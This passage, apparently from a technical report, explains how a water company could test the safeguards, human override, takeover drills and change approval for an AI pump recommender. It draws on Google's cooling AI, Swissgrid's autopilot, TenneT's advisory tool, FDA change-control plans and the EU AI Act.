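Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% when direct control launched to about 30% nine months later. The measure was power used per unit of cooling, which accounts for changes in how much cooling the servers needed but not for changes in the weather. They do not mention adjusting for weather.

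The published graph shows a trailing twelve-month average that begins in September 2017. Direct control had been running for only a few months by then, so the early points must either cover less than a year or include months before it began. If they cover less than a year, the seasons could produce much of the rise. Suppose an AI that never improved saved 12% in warm months and 36% from October to April. Its running average would be 12% in September and about 31% the following May. The published average kept improving into July, which is harder to explain this way, so the AI may well have improved too. The graph also shows training data growing from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same months, but this does not prove that the additional data increased the savings.

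A historical baseline also cannot show how the older rules would have performed in the same months. If the baseline predates the 2016 recommendations, some of the improvement may come from practices the operators had already learned and could have kept without giving the AI control. The 40%, 12% and 30% figures should not be read as one series, because they are different measures and may have different baselines.

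The 2022 trial by Luo and colleagues, at two sites outside Google's data centres, provides more careful public evidence and found smaller savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the 2016 figure remains the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards acted or operators took over, so outsiders cannot judge how well that part of the design worked.

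### Testing the safeguards

The water company could copy most of Google's safeguards. Each one needs its own test, because most are inactive during normal operation and a broken one would go unnoticed.

A limit check is independent only if it can still catch the recommender's errors. If engineers copy the recommender's limits and the pump controller's limits from one file, a misplaced decimal point in that file will make both wrong. To test the controller, they can send it forbidden commands from a test account, each slightly beyond a limit, and confirm that it refuses and logs every one. They should also send commands that are harmless individually but harmful together. For example, stopping and starting a pump in alternate quarter-hours makes 48 starts a day, all of which would pass a check that assesses each command separately.

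An uncertainty cut-off works only if the recommender's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Suppose each demand forecast comes with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 forecasts, about 100 should miss. If 250 miss, the ranges are too narrow and the cut-off will let through proposals it should block. Engineers should repeat the count for mornings and for hot days, when this error would do more damage. They also need to know what happens when the cut-off rejects every option.

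The timing of a low-confidence warning also matters. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) describes an earlier proposal for a power-grid assistant that alerts operators in advance when its confidence is low. An operator who learns at 04:00 that the recommender has low confidence about the morning peak can fill the reservoir first, but the same warning is much less useful at 06:30. A confidence cut-off will not detect a frozen sensor, though, because the recommender's confidence can be very high even when the reading is wrong.

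A timeout returns control to the level rule if no fresh command arrives within, say, 20 minutes. Engineers can test the simplest failure, a lost connection, by unplugging the network cable. A timer that only checks whether messages arrive would miss a recommender that has stopped calculating but keeps sending its last command. Each command should therefore include the time of the readings it was based on, so that the timeout can detect old data. Engineers can test this by feeding the recommender readings that are an hour old.

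In a smooth transfer, the new controller starts from the equipment's present state. If the recommender has let the level fall to 2.6 m, the level rule may start both pumps at once, and the surge could damage old pipes. A smoother transfer starts one pump, waits five minutes, then starts the other. Engineers should test the transfer at difficult moments, such as just after a pump has stopped. The float switch has to bypass the delay because maintaining the water supply in an emergency matters more than avoiding a surge.

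Engineers can test the automatic return at 2.4 m without draining the reservoir by temporarily raising the threshold to just above the current level and checking whether the level rule takes over. They should also count false alarms. If 0.1% of the 96 daily checks trigger the fallback unnecessarily, there will be a false alarm about once every ten days, and someone will eventually be tempted to loosen the threshold. After a genuine return, a person should have to re-enable the recommender, because otherwise control could switch back and forth as the level moves around 2.4 m.

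3GPP's specification includes a similar loop, in which a function changes a setting and then monitors the network for a fixed period. The system stores the earlier configuration if needed and can restore it if the results are unsatisfactory. The operator may have a chance to confirm the fallback first, which prevents needless reversals but could delay a necessary one.

Restoring an old antenna setting in a mobile network largely restores the old coverage, but a water company that restores an old pump setting still has to replace the water that customers have used. With both pumps running during the morning peak, the reservoir gains only 240 − 208 = 32 m³ an hour, so recovering from a 20 cm drop takes about three hours. The company can reverse its decision in seconds, but it has to set the threshold high enough to allow for this slow recovery.

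### Human override and habit

Gamble and Gao write that human override "is always available and will supersede any AI actions". The water company's vendor will probably promise something similar. That promise depends on whether an operator notices the problem, can reach the control, and knows what to do with the pumps afterwards, and whether the software carries out the override, all of which the company can test.

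Engineers can test the software by having an operator press the override just after the recommender issues a command, and checking that neither that command nor the next one reaches a pump. They should repeat the test from the backup console and with the main network down, since Rogers's staff lost access when the network failed.

Operators are harder to test because their behavior changes with practice. In its 2024 paper on AI in system operations, NERC describes how operators can drift from checking an AI system's proposals to approving them without checking. The confirmation step still appears in the procedure and the log, but it no longer protects the network. This may be worse than openly giving the recommender control, because the company thinks it still has a safeguard.

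The time operators take to accept a proposal gives some indication of whether they are still checking it. If the median falls from 40 seconds to three, they have either become very good at reading proposals or stopped reading them. To find out which, the company can plant bad proposals and block them before they reach the pumps. If operators caught 18 of 20 in the first quarter and nine of 20 in the fourth, their checks would be only half as effective at stopping bad proposals.

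The company can also require confirmation only for proposals that differ from the level rule. Operators then get about five requests a day instead of 96 and can think about each one, but they look at the zone less often. NERC warns that people who stop following a process lose awareness of it and may then have to take over suddenly when the automation cannot cope. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, also warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the network.

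CISA and ASD's ACSC add that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. One remedy is to run the zone without the recommender one day a week. This cuts the average saving by a seventh, from 40 to about 34 kWh a day. Even the lower bound, which falls from 27 to about 23 kWh, still covers the licence fee.

### Takeover drills

A takeover drill gives operators a fault without telling them what it is, and records how they respond. The company should run drills on every shift, mostly without notice, because a crew that knows when a drill will start will already be watching the screen.

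A frozen level sensor is the most useful fault to practise, because the level rule does not protect against it. Suppose the sensor is stuck and the recommender has stopped both pumps during the morning peak, with the true level at 2.6 m. After about half an hour, the level calculated from the flows is 20 cm below the reading and the alarm sounds. The operators then have just over two hours to recognise that the sensor is wrong, read the second gauge and start the pumps by hand before the reservoir reaches its 1.5 m minimum. The agencies similarly recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

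The company can run most of these drills on a simulator connected to the real control screens, and a few on the live zone at quiet hours. For each drill it should record:

- the time from the alarm to the first operator response
- the time until someone identifies the fault correctly
- the time until the right pumps are running
- the lowest level and pressure reached
- any wrong action along the way, such as switching to the level rule while the sensor is frozen

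The pass mark might be 15 minutes from the alarm to the right pumps running, during which the water level would fall by about 10 cm at peak demand. Every crew should have to meet it, not just the average. If six crews take 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 35 minutes, the average of about ten minutes would pass, but one crew cannot yet run the zone safely. The company should find out why before that crew works a shift with the recommender in control. The delay may have a simple cause, such as the second gauge being behind a locked door.

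Operators also need to know how to work around a failed recommender for more than a few hours. CISA and its co-authors advise updating existing safety and incident procedures to include an AI system's new failure states and ways to bypass or replace the system. One drill a year could assume the recommender is unavailable for a week.

### Whether to give an AI system control at all

Some engineers would keep the recommender in advisory mode no matter how well these tests went. The agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop because of safety concerns and the risk that AI systems respond too slowly for some industrial processes. NERC's 2024 paper leaves the final decision to grid operators. A wrong action on a power grid can cause failures that spread faster than people can react, so there is a good case for catching it before it is carried out.

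3GPP and Google accept automatic action without a person confirming each change. A mobile network may have thousands of cells, and confirming 10,000 changes a day at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours of work. A bad setting usually affects one area and is easy to reverse, though it can still cause harm if it drops emergency calls. In a data centre, the local control system can refuse a bad command, and the older rules can take over.

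The two positions overlap. The agencies advise limiting active control rather than banning it, and where AI actively updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors and other points at which a person can intervene. Google built in several of these. Whether a person should approve each action remains in dispute, and two European grid operators have answered that question differently.

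#### Swissgrid's autopilot

Swissgrid runs the Swiss transmission grid. When generation and consumption differ from plan, it has to activate balancing energy quickly, choosing among reserves that differ in speed and price. In May 2024, it gave its operators an AI tool, the Optimizer, that forecast the imbalance and supported their decisions. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, operators were sceptical and hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise the usage rate. In May 2025, the tool became an autopilot that activates balancing energy itself.

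Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* says that staff have hardly any time for manual analysis on a busy day and that the real-time problem is more than people can analyse. If that is right, asking an operator to approve each activation would add delay but very little judgement.

The reported results are good. In November 2025, slides from Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) put the autopilot's share of activations at 96% and the average imbalance forecast error at 51 MW, against 81 MW for the human operators. They also projected annual costs of €198 million instead of €256 million. That projection was made about six months after the switch, but Swissgrid's annual report also credits the autopilot with saving tens of millions of francs so far.

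The autopilot saves money by activating more of the cheaper reserves early and using less of the expensive automatic reserve. When its forecast is wrong, it may have to activate energy in the opposite direction, and these counter-activations rose by about a tenth. Swissgrid calls this approach riskier but economically optimal. The risk is easier to accept because the automatic reserve can correct many of the remaining errors, so a typical mistake costs money rather than causing a blackout.

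How Swissgrid made the decision is less convincing. Steiner describes a meeting at which the teams decided to "simply give it a try", with the shared goal of making the usage rate as high as possible. A high usage rate does not show that the tool's proposals are good. Steiner mentions no pass mark or fallback test before the switch, although Swissgrid may have had both.

Swissgrid expected a new pricing system in January 2026 to cause problems. The new prices encourage electricity traders and suppliers to help correct imbalances, so they and the autopilot could respond to the same shortage and overshoot. The forecasting model was trained on two years of data from the old pricing system, so it could not predict this reaction. Swissgrid planned to combine it with a model trained on recent data, and to add monitoring, alarms and joint training for staff. Swissgrid (2026) still described the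 activation as automatic in February 2026, with operators regularly checking the results.

#### TenneT's GridOptions

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has kept its GridOptions tool in advisory mode. The tool looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by reconfiguring substations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It shows operators several options, with evidence for and against each, so they have no single proposal to accept out of habit. This design is meant to discourage both blind trust and blanket rejection.

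The tool was still purely advisory in the most recent account, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, April 2026). The three authors, two of them from TenneT, want the next version to let operators question the AI and refine its plans, but do not propose giving it control.

The paper's reasoning depends on how much time operators have. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain, but operators have time to compare scenarios. Within the day, they can build a set of plans and adopt them as the forecast becomes more certain. In real time, the problem is clear but time is short. Even then, in the proposed design, the operator responds to an unexpected outage by limiting the AI to one region and a calculation of under five minutes, then choosing a plan. The paper bases this design on two sessions with operators in TenneT's control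 room and does not test whether it would lead to better decisions than automatic action.

Both companies run power grids, but how much control to hand over also depends on the decisions being automated. GridOptions proposes changes to the layout of the grid, often hours ahead, and a bad one could overload other lines. A person has time to think and may have information the tool lacks, such as that a maintenance crew is working at a substation. Swissgrid's autopilot makes frequent purchases under time pressure, with another reserve as backup.

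#### The water company's choice

With a single zone, the water company's situation is closer to TenneT's. Checking 96 proposals at a minute each takes 1.6 hours a day, and the reservoir usually allows time for this. Active control also brings little benefit. At €0.20 per kWh, saving 40 kWh a day is worth €8, half of which goes on the licence fee. One takeover drill would cost more than a week's net savings.

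If the company extended the recommender to 30 zones, operators would receive 2,880 proposals a day, and checking them all would take 48 hours of work a day. Either the company would have to hire several more people or operators would stop reading the proposals. Confirming only the 5% that differ from the level rule would mean 144 proposals and about 2.4 hours of work a day. The company could reduce that further by letting the recommender act alone at night, when mistakes take longest to cause harm, and still requiring a person's approval during the morning peak.

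## When an approval has to be renewed

The company's approval covers version 4.2 of the recommender in one supply zone, and both will change after the trial. The vendor will release version 4.3, a technician will recalibrate a sensor, and a developer will build 200 houses at the edge of the zone. The company has to review the approval when it expires on 21 September, but some changes need a review sooner, and others need only an afternoon of checks.

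### Which evidence survives a change

A test result holds as long as the things it depended on stay the same. The bench tests of the float switch depended only on the switch, so they remain valid after any change to the recommender. The saving of 40 kWh a day depended on the model, the pumps, the customers and the level rule, so almost any change can make it outdated.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Tests to repeat |
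|---|---|---|
| Model: the vendor retrains it or releases a new version | Float switch tests; operators' takeover drills | Log checks in observation-only mode; tests of how predictions respond to pump settings; fallback tests; a live comparison before anyone claims the same saving |
| Model: the vendor alters a hosted model, or someone edits a prompt | The same, once the company knows about the change | The same, after comparing old and new proposals on identical readings |
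| Network: a technician recalibrates the level sensor | Float switch tests; limits on pump starts | Data-feed checks; alarm levels; a few days in observation-only mode |
| Network: the company replaces a pump | Accuracy of demand forecasts | Energy comparison; pump limits; transfer to the level rule; float switch with the new pump |
| Network: new houses raise demand | Results for conditions inside the tested envelope | Live comparison at the higher demand; takeover times, because the reservoir empties faster |
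| Use: the company grants wider authority | Sensor checks; accuracy of demand forecasts | Hazard assessment; account permissions; live test of the new actions; full sign-off |

If the recommender runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change its model without the company knowing. If it contains a language model, editing one sentence of its prompt (the model's written instructions) can change its proposals even though the version number stays the same. To detect either change, the company can send the recommender the same 200 recorded readings every morning and compare its answers with the approved ones. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build randomness into language models, so for these models the company should look for a change in the pattern of answers rather than for exact matches. The agencies also advise operators to make vendors disclose where they host their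 models, and to ask whether the product can run on site.

Repairs can reduce a model's accuracy as much as faults can. Luo and colleagues found that their cooling controller had learned to correct for some badly calibrated sensors. Suppose the pump recommender has learned that the level sensor reads 10 cm too high. After a technician fixes the sensor, the model will still correct for the old error and underestimate the volume of water by 50 m³.

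A change of use can be just as easy to miss. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the cut-off score in a recruitment system through the vendor's settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. If someone at the water company lowers the minimum planned level from 2.6 m to 2.3 m, the reserve shrinks by 150 m³, or about 43 minutes of supply at the morning peak. The trial never included that level, so the change gives the recommender more authority and needs a new approval.

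### Retraining every night

Suppose version 4.3 retrains itself every night on all the data it has collected so far, as the cooling controller that saved 9% and 13% in live tests did. The company would have to renew its approval every day if each retraining counted as a new system. But if none did, the model running the pumps after seven weeks would have been retrained 49 times since the company tested it.

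The company cannot give each version its own live trial, because it needed 112 days to show that the saving covered the licence fee, and each nightly version is in control for only one day. Luo and colleagues could not compare a few designs of their model during the live experiments, because each design would have had to run long enough to encounter a variety of conditions.

Their trials measured savings from the retraining procedure as a whole, though, not from any one version of the model, so those results apply for longer than a day. If the water company wants to approve nightly retraining, it should run a trial with nightly retraining switched on. Its own trial used a frozen model, so it provides very little evidence about later versions.

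### Freezing the model

The simplest answer is to stop the model from changing, which the company already does by disabling remote updates under its change record. The trial results then still apply to the model in control until the zone changes.

A frozen model slowly goes out of date. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend continuously updating models with new operational data and validating them in simulation before deployment. The harm from freezing a model depends on how fast the network changes. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose efficiency over months to years as scale and dirt build up. A water zone may well change at a similar pace.

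Each extra night of retraining also adds less value as data accumulate. After 30 days of readings, another day adds about 3% to the training data, and after a year it adds about 0.3%. Retraining twice a year, with new tests each time, would probably capture most of the benefit. However, a model that adapts within days has an advantage just after a sudden change, such as a sensor repair. A company with a frozen model would have to return control to the level rule while it retrained and tested the replacement.

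### Approving the retraining procedure

The second answer is to approve the way the model changes instead of each changed model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already does this. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can set out certain future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

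The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, and the current edition, FDA (2025), keeps them. A plan for the pumps could follow the same outline:

| Part of the plan | What the FDA asks for | Possible entry for the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Nightly retraining on two years of readings; same sensors, outputs and limits |
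| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | 60 whole days kept out of training; forecast error at most 5% above that of version 4.2; a pass on every test of pump settings |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | Small losses that add up over many nights; a faulty sensor that corrupts the training data |

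The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. The comparison with the original matters because small increases in error can compound. If the company compared each night's model only with the previous night's and allowed its forecast error to be 1% larger, the error could be 63% larger after 49 nights (1.01⁴⁹ ≈ 1.63), although every version had passed. With a limit of 5% above version 4.2's error, the fifth 1% increase would fail.

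If a version misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles a pump recommender. Software recommends ventilator settings, and a healthcare provider enters them. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, for whom it previously had too little data. If the manufacturer follows the planned tests and meets the criteria, it can release the update. In a second version, the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The FDA would then require a new application, even though the plan had listed the retraining. The water company should adopt the same rule, because a fixed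 test is of little use if the people who run it can replace it.

Engineers who keep adjusting the procedure until versions pass the same nightly test will also gradually fit it to the 60 test days, even though those days stay out of the training data. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. The company could replace ten of the 60 days each month and keep another set of days that nobody looks at until the approval is due for renewal.

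### Where the medical precedent fails

Much medical software can be tested on stored cases. For example, a manufacturer can run a new version on old X-rays and compare its answers with those of specialists. Like the observation-only log, a nightly test on stored pump readings can find a bad forecast but cannot measure a saving. The FDA's ventilator example has the same difficulty. There the manufacturer collects new clinical data on patient outcomes before it releases the update, which would be impossible to do every night for the pumps.

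The recommender also produces much of its own training data because, unlike a program that reads X-rays, it changes the system that the data comes from. If it starts to keep the reservoir low at night, the next model will be trained on data from a zone with a low reservoir.

The FDA generally wants test data from several sites that did not supply the training data, but the water company has only one zone. The company also has fewer independent reviewers. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan may face seizure of its product or a court order. The water company would approve and enforce its own plan unless it brought in someone from outside.

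Rejecting an update is safe only if the old version still works. After a pump replacement, every new version might fail the test because the test uses days recorded with the old pump, while the version in control gets worse each week. Three failures in a row should therefore return the zone to the level rule until an engineer has found out why the updates failed.

The FDA will consider plans that let software install updates without human review, but it notes that such updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how much they can change. Most of the precedent therefore supports occasional retraining with a person checking the results, which is also what the water company could manage.

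### Trying out an update before it takes control

The third answer is to return each update to observation-only mode before it takes control. This works even with nightly retraining. Each version could log proposals for seven days and then take control for one day, so seven versions would be under observation at any time and the one in control would always be a week old.

A week at this stage would reveal a broken data feed or an absurd proposal, but not much else. If the new version differs from the one in control in 2% of quarter-hours, engineers get only about 13 differences to review, and none of those proposals reaches the pumps. The company should use this stage to screen new versions before the other tests, not to replace those tests.

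A report by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses when a modified general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, should count as a new model. It suggests a way to decide which updates need more attention. One approach measures the change in behaviour directly by comparing the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The other estimates the change indirectly from how the model was altered. The direct approach is quick for the pumps, because the company can replay a year of readings through both versions in minutes and count the differences by hour and season. An update that changes 0.1% of proposals, all at night, needs less testing than one that changes 10% of them in the morning peak. As with the agreement rate, though, a small count does not prove that an update is safe.

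Qin and colleagues propose four checks for every upgrade and tested them on the simulated robot arm. The new version must still accept the same commands, stay within existing rules, behave acceptably, and leave the recovery methods working. A new pump model might fail the fourth check by planning for a lower reservoir, which would leave too little water for the level rule when that rule takes over.

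In one experiment, installing upgrades without checks gave a higher success rate than installing them with checks (72.9% against 67.4%), but by the last of six rounds 60% of the unchecked activations were unsafe. With checks, none were unsafe. The faults were planted, so real upgrades would probably show a smaller difference. The rollback result is more worrying, because when a new version went wrong after activation, returning to the old one succeeded in only 79.8% of cases.

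Rollback may be harder still in a water zone. Qin and colleagues note that common release methods, such as giving an update to a few users first, come from web services that keep no state between requests. A reservoir, however, keeps the effects of every earlier setting. The previous model may also no longer fit the zone. If the technician repaired the level sensor on Tuesday, going back to Monday's model brings back the 10 cm correction, which is wrong for the repaired sensor. The company should therefore fall back to the level rule first and restore an older model only after checking what has changed since.

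### A control chart for prediction errors

None of these answers helps if the zone changes and nobody notices. Drift monitoring means checking regularly whether a model still fits the network. Energy savings are slow to show a change in fit. If the company turns the recommender off one day a week, seven weeks give seven comparisons and a standard error of about 60 ÷ √7, or 23 kWh a day. The company might not be able to tell if the saving fell from 40 kWh a day to zero.

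Prediction errors respond faster. Each day, the company records eₜ, the energy the pumps used minus the energy the model predicted for the settings they followed. Suppose these errors averaged zero in the trial, with a standard deviation of 20 kWh. A basic control chart raises an alarm when an error is more than three standard deviations, or 60 kWh, from zero in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a false alarm occurs about once a year.

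That chart is slow to detect small shifts. If worn pumps add 20 kWh a day, it takes 44 days on average to sound an alarm, almost the whole term of the approval. A weighted average of recent errors does better:

zₜ = 0.2 × eₜ + 0.8 × zₜ₋₁

alarm if zₜ is beyond ±3 × 20 × √(0.2 ÷ 1.8) = ±20 kWh

This version detects the same shift in about 11 days on average. If every error were 40 kWh, the basic chart would give no alarm, while z would rise from 8 to 14.4, 19.5 and 23.6, triggering an alarm on the fourth day. Errors during hot spells tend to be similar, so both charts will give more false alarms than the theory predicts.

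CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest a related method, statistical process control, for spotting outliers in the output of a maintenance-prediction system. Charting outputs can reveal an unusual proposal, but operators can find errors that look normal only by comparing the model's predictions with meter readings.

Nightly retraining can keep the chart from showing that the network has changed. If the pumps wear slowly, each new model learns their latest energy use and its errors stay small, even as the zone becomes less like it was in the trial. The company should therefore keep a frozen copy of version 4.2 in observation-only mode and chart its errors too. If the frozen copy's errors grow while the current model's do not, the network has changed and the current model has adjusted to it through retraining. Someone then has to decide whether the old safety results still apply.

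Good control can also hide a failing model. A reservoir may stay within its limits because it holds hours of supply, or because the local controllers correct mistakes. When control is steady, the pumps follow nearly the same pattern every day, so a model can predict energy use well without having learned what a different setting would do. Luo and colleagues found this fault in a model trained on the old controller's records. A recommender that settles into a routine could reintroduce the fault by filling its training data with its own repeated choices. Luo and colleagues' controller sometimes deliberately chose actions with less certain results, which produced more varied data. The water company could vary settings within safe limits at night, and it should repeat the one-pump and two-pump test on every new model, even if its errors are very small.

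### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act's definition, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

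The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the recital exempts changes that were "pre-determined" by the provider and covered by the initial assessment. Nightly retraining that meets these conditions could therefore continue without a new assessment, much as it could under an FDA plan.

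The exception depends heavily on the first assessment. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define its scope. A vendor could describe its planned changes so loosely that almost any later version fits. The FDA's preference for a few specific, testable changes is a better model for the company's contract. CERRE also points out that anyone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its provider, with a provider's duties. A water company should ask its lawyers whether this applies before it retrains the model or extends its purpose.

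All this applies only if the recommender is high-risk, which has become less likely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the definition of a safety component. According to one of its recitals, systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation have no safety function. But the amended definition, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so the doubt about fire hydrants remains. According to CERRE, the agreed text moved the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

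The legal test also applies to one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The scoring system's vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now have a slightly different meaning, and the other systems may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. If the pump recommender takes its demand forecast from another supplier, an update to the forecasting model could have the same effect. The company would then need to repeat its log checks, even though its own model had not changed and the law did not require the checks.
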